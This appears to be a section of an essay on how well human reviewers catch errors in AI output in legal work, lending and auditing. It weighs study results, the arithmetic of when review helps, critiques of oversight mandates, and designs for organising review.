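The students' finished work contained 11 hallucinations with o1-preview and three with Vincent. The 2025 version of *AI-Powered Lawyering* reports that students using Vincent produced about as many as students using no AI. If every student finished, they wrote 254 pieces with each tool, so at most about 4% of the o1-preview pieces and 1% of the Vincent pieces contained a hallucination. Without a count of the hallucinations in the tools' raw answers, we can't tell from these low rates whether the students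 caught most of them or none.

In a later trial, about 100 students at the University of Minnesota had 20 minutes to improve a legal memo they had written, using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Minnesota Law's *Research Insights* reports that weaker drafts often got better, while stronger ones sometimes got worse. The students with good drafts were in effect reviewing the model's suggestions, and some accepted changes they should have refused. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?* quotes the researchers advising lawyers against using AI under "artificially tight time constraints or when cognitively fatigued".

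The same trial gives some reassurance that using AI doesn't weaken reviewers' skills. Students who had used AI to summarise the law in an earlier task did better than the others on a later task that everyone did without AI. The trial covered only a few hours of one kind of work, so it doesn't show what happens to a lawyer's judgement after five years of reading drafts instead of writing them.

### Loan specialists and auditors

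In lending, researchers can compare a decision with what the borrower later did. Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, had 150 loan officers, underwriters and processors judge simplified versions of real applications, with a bonus of ten cents for each correct decision. Some saw only the application, others also saw an AI model's estimate of the risk, and the rest saw the application and whether the estimate was above or below a cut-off.

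The specialists did best when they were told only whether the AI's estimate for an applicant was above or below 50%. This group was 6 percentage points more accurate than the group with no AI, and 4 points more accurate and about 7% faster than the group that saw the full estimate.

The specialists' own reading of the applications added no useful information to the model's prediction, so on average they gained nothing by departing from it. The simpler display seems to have kept them closer to the prediction. Dreyfuss and Hoong calculate that the 4-point improvement closed 40% of the gap to the best possible decisions. That implies a gap of about 10 points, so always following the model would have beaten even the best group of specialists by roughly 6 points.

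Loan officers add more when they have information the model lacks. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, studied a small-business lender. The company let software make all its lending decisions from 2021 and brought loan officers back in 2023, according to *The value of Man in AI and Man*, a summary of the research. The officers added more profit beyond the AI's recommendations where "soft" information mattered, such as an impression of the owner that isn't recorded in any database. They added less where their own interests conflicted with the lender's. The study covered only loans approved in 2024, so it can't show whether the officers turned away good borrowers.

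Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment by Tian Lu that shows how reviewers can improve on an accurate model. The gains came from a fairly small set of cases, typically ones in which the model's stated reasons seemed to contradict each other. Reviewers who could see those reasons didn't overrule the model much more often, but they chose better cases to overrule. They wrongly rejected fewer good borrowers without approving significantly more bad ones. Decisions got worse when reviewers disagreed with the model too often.

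Auditors can also err by rejecting good advice, and a firm that trains its staff only to distrust AI could make this problem worse. Gies Business (2026) describes two experiments that tested whether auditors become more willing to use AI-supported advice after writing about their strongest professional skills.

### When the model is better than its reviewer

The loan experiment fits a broader pattern. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments and compared people working with AI against the better of the two working alone. On average, the combination did 0.23 standard deviations worse, according to The Living Library's *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. Combining the two tended to help when the person was better than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better. The losses were in decision tasks, while content-creation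 tasks went significantly better.

This is a demanding comparison, because an employer may not know in advance whether the person or the AI is better. A combination that beats the person alone still counts as a loss here if the AI alone does better.

Some arithmetic shows why review gets harder to justify as a model improves. Suppose a model makes yes-or-no decisions and is right with probability p. The reviewer reverses a share a of its wrong decisions and a share b of its right ones. Review raises accuracy only if

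(1 − p) × a > p × b

If a model is right 80% of the time, human review improves accuracy only when the reviewer is more than four times as likely to reverse a wrong decision as a right one. The ratio must exceed 19 for a model that is right 95% of the time, and 99 for one that is right 99% of the time.

Take 1,000 decisions by a model that is right 95% of the time. A reviewer who reverses 40% of the 50 wrong ones corrects 20. If the same reviewer also reverses 3% of the 950 right ones, that creates about 28 new errors, and the review has done harm. At 1%, it creates about ten, and the review is worthwhile. So a reviewer who is less accurate than the model can still help, but only by overruling it rarely and for good reasons. (The formula treats all errors as equally costly. If wrongly dismissing someone is much worse than wrongly keeping them, it makes sense to reverse more dismissals.)

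Models already outperform experts on some legal questions. Leodex's *Stanford Study* reports that AI answers to 40 questions about contract law beat answers from 16 law professors in about 75% of nearly 3,000 blind comparisons. Reviewers flagged 3.5% of the AI answers as potentially harmful, compared with 12.1% of the professors'. If a professor rewrote every AI answer to suit their own view, the answers might well become worse overall.

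But checking a source, unlike giving a second opinion, doesn't require better judgement than the model's. A junior associate who could never have found the right appeal decision can still open it and see that page 511 doesn't contain the quotation. Checking citations and figures should therefore remain worthwhile for longer than having a person second-guess a good prediction.

Reviewers may catch a smaller share of errors as errors become rarer. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people look for tools in cluttered images that resembled luggage scans. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Reading a brief is a different task, but a lawyer who has just checked 300 good citations in a row could easily slacken in the same way. If a better model cuts bad citations from 5%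 to 1% and the reviewer's catch rate falls from 80% to 60%, the bad citations that get through still fall from 1% to 0.4% of the total. The client is better off, though the review contributes less to that result.

### Green's objection to human oversight

Ben Green, who studies algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, argues that requiring human oversight can make things worse. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) surveys 41 policies and finds two connected faults. The policies expect people to notice and correct an algorithm's mistakes, but the evidence suggests that they can't. And because the policies assume that this oversight works, an agency may feel safe adopting an algorithm it should have rejected or repaired. When the algorithm harms somebody, the agency and its supplier can blame the employee who approved the decision.

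Green thinks that letting that employee overrule the algorithm doesn't solve the problem, because people often overrule it in the wrong cases. They may also lack the time to do better. Hindi (2025), in *Green*, quotes him as saying that overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review. Green thinks the agency should justify the algorithm before adopting it, produce evidence that the planned oversight works, and submit both to public review and approval.

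In a field experiment at a large German savings bank, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025, *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*) gave bankers an AI model's advice on investing in personal loans and let them decide what to tell customers. The bankers changed the advice without lowering its average quality. Customers followed it more closely when they knew a banker had been involved, especially for riskier loans. A follow-up online experiment suggested that they did so because of emotional trust, not because they believed the banker and the AI gave better advice together.

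The customers gained from this trust because the advice was good, but they would have lost money if it had been bad. The experiment shows that a human reviewer can make people feel safer for reasons unrelated to whether the reviewer catches errors, although the bank isn't a government agency.

One reply to Green is that people can perform the oversight under the right conditions, as Lu's evaluators did. This weakens the claim that they can't, but it fits Green's proposal well, because a lender that ran an experiment like Lu's would have the evidence Green wants agencies to produce.

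Another reply is that reviewers do more than correct errors. *Crediting Humans* (2025), a paper on consumer lending, notes that people in these systems help users deal with the software and make it clear who is accountable. A rejected borrower may benefit from talking to a person even if that person rarely changes the result. The accountability role is harder to defend because it can mean blaming an employee who had no realistic chance of finding the error, which is what Green objects to.

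Whether an imperfect reviewer helps depends on what would happen without one. If an employer is going to use a ranking tool anyway, a recruiter who catches one wrongful rejection in five is better than nobody. But if the employer or the regulator accepted the tool only because a recruiter would check its decisions, applicants may have been better off without the promise of review. This effect would be hard for researchers to measure, because they can't observe which systems organisations would have rejected without that promise.

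The strength of the objection also varies across the three fields. It is strongest for judgements about workers, where the reviewer has little to compare the output with. It is weak for legal citations, because anyone with access to the database can check whether a case exists, and a law firm that skips this check can't claim the task was beyond human ability.

### When checking uses up the time saved

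Reviewers can catch more errors by spending longer on each document, but this uses up time the AI tool was usually meant to save. In *The Verification-Value Paradox*, Yuvaraj (2025) argues that any efficiency lawyers gain from AI brings a correspondingly greater need to check its output by hand. The tool's net value is the work it saves minus the work of checking, and Yuvaraj expects this to be negligible in much of legal practice. Lawyers can't solve the problem by checking less, because they owe courts honesty and accuracy.

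In the trial by Schwarcz and colleagues, AI reduced the time students took on five of the six tasks by between 12% and 37%. As a rough illustration, suppose it saves a quarter of the time on a 16-hour brief with 40 citations. The lawyer gains four hours, or six minutes per citation. The students' times already included any checking they did, but they didn't risk a fine for citing a fake case, so a careful lawyer would check more. If the extra checking takes three minutes per citation, she keeps two of the four hours. At six minutes she gains nothing, and at ten she loses more than two and a half hours.

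Six minutes isn't long to open a decision, find the cited page and read enough around it to be sure of the holding. A lawyer who does her own research has done most of that reading by the time she writes the sentence, but with an AI draft she has to do it afterwards.

Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), a practitioner's reply, objects that Yuvaraj has no new empirical evidence and that lawyers adopt AI for parts of a case, not all of it. Yuvaraj does call the idea a hypothesis in the University of Auckland's *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025). The effort of checking need not rise in step with the time saved. A lawyer who knows a set of 60 emails well can have AI arrange them by date and check the result in minutes. The paradox is most convincing for court filings, where a lawyer has to check every citation however good the tool is.

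The burden of review can also grow while models improve. Liu and colleagues gave the same 92 drafting requests to eight versions of ChatGPT and looked up the cases in the replies. Early versions invented or misidentified about 25% of their citations. The rate fell to 1.2% in a 2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.6% in GPT-5.1. Newer versions also cited more cases per document, and less famous ones, which take longer to check.

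Lawyers rarely know where an AI tool tends to fail, so they usually can't save time by checking only those parts of its work. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) points out that nobody has measured most tools on the tasks lawyers use them for, and that a tool's performance can change even when its version name doesn't. A lawyer must therefore check everything or accept a risk she can't estimate. If she certifies that she reviewed a document, the certificate doesn't show whether she caught its errors.

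### Comparing review designs

No experiment has compared all the common ways of organising a review on the same documents. The evidence on each is uneven, but it is enough to show that they catch different errors.

| Design | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Source-by-source checklist | False citations, quotations and figures | Omissions, and newer or better sources |
| Deciding before seeing the AI's answer | Results the reviewer can work out alone | Mistakes the reviewer would make too |
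| Seeded errors | Inattention, and the kinds of error reviewers overlook | Errors unlike the planted ones |
| Second reader | The first reader's slips | Whatever both find hard |
| Automated citation checker | Nonexistent cases and mismatched names | Many wrong page numbers |
| Authority and time to reject | Nothing directly, but reviewers can act on what they find | Errors that nobody noticed |

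A checklist makes a reviewer open every source, whereas most participants in the experiment with the fictional assistant Theta never opened one. Reviewers can still reach the wrong conclusion after opening a source, as the physicians in the dermatology study did when they accepted passages that didn't prove the answer. A useful checklist would therefore require the lawyer to copy out the sentence that supports the claim, since a lawyer can easily tick a box without reading. To find omissions, it also needs a question that doesn't come from the draft, such as "Which months of pay records did the client send?"

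Reviewers are less likely to over-rely on an AI's answer if they decide for themselves first. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested designs that made people think before accepting AI advice, such as by asking for their own decision first. These designs reduced overreliance compared with only showing explanations, but participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most. Deciding first doesn't always prevent overreliance, either. In the LSAT experiment by Bo and colleagues, participants had already answered for themselves, but 56% of those who disagreed with wrong advice still switched to it. Deciding first is also more practical for some tasks than others. A reviewer can work out the sales manager's notice pay in a minute with a calculator, but would have to write a whole memo to review one this way.

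Seeding errors, which means planting mistakes to see whether reviewers find them, is the only one of these designs that measures the reviewers' catch rate. Suppose a firm plants 20 false citations in a batch of drafts, and its reviewers find 14 of them along with seven real errors. If real errors are as easy to find as planted ones, the reviewers caught about 70% of the real errors too, so the drafts contained about ten and about three remain. With only 20 planted errors, the catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 88%. The firm also has to remove every planted error before filing so that no invented case reaches a court.

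A second reviewer helps most if they look for different things from the first. In the opening example, two similar reviewers left a 19% chance of an error in the brief. Suppose the firm instead tells the second reviewer to concentrate on holdings and page numbers, and this reviewer catches 80% of the hard errors but only half of the easy ones, or 58% of all errors. The chance that an error remains falls to about 10%, even though the second reviewer now catches a smaller share of errors than before.

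Software can take on part of this work. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from real briefs and asked AI models to find them with the help of legal databases. For every 100 errors, GPT-5 found about 84 and raised about 120 false alarms. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running the Opus 4.8 model, found about 63 and raised about 20 false alarms. A firm most worried about missing errors might prefer GPT-5, but a lawyer who has to investigate 120 false alarms may start ignoring them. The test excerpts also contained far more errors than most real briefs do, so an even larger share of the alarms would be false in practice.

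GPT-5 found 95% of the quotations in which researchers had replaced just a word or two with a synonym. Few human readers would spot these changes without comparing the texts word by word. It found only 53% of wrong page numbers, partly because free databases often lack the printed page numbers. It also flagged a quarter of the genuine citations that were missing from CourtListener, a free collection of American decisions. Someone without a lawyer who relied on such a checker might delete a real case that helps them. Newer models may do better, but they would still need access to the missing pages.

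Human review doesn't help if the reviewer can't act on an error or has no reason to look for one. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) cites research finding that service workers skip checking AI-generated content mainly because nobody is paying attention to the errors. An employer can find out whether its reviewers have real authority by recording how often they change or reject a draft. If a recruiter has approved 2,000 recommendations in a row, either the tool is exceptionally good or the recruiter isn't reviewing them. The employer can test this by adding a few deliberate errors and seeing whether the recruiter catches them.
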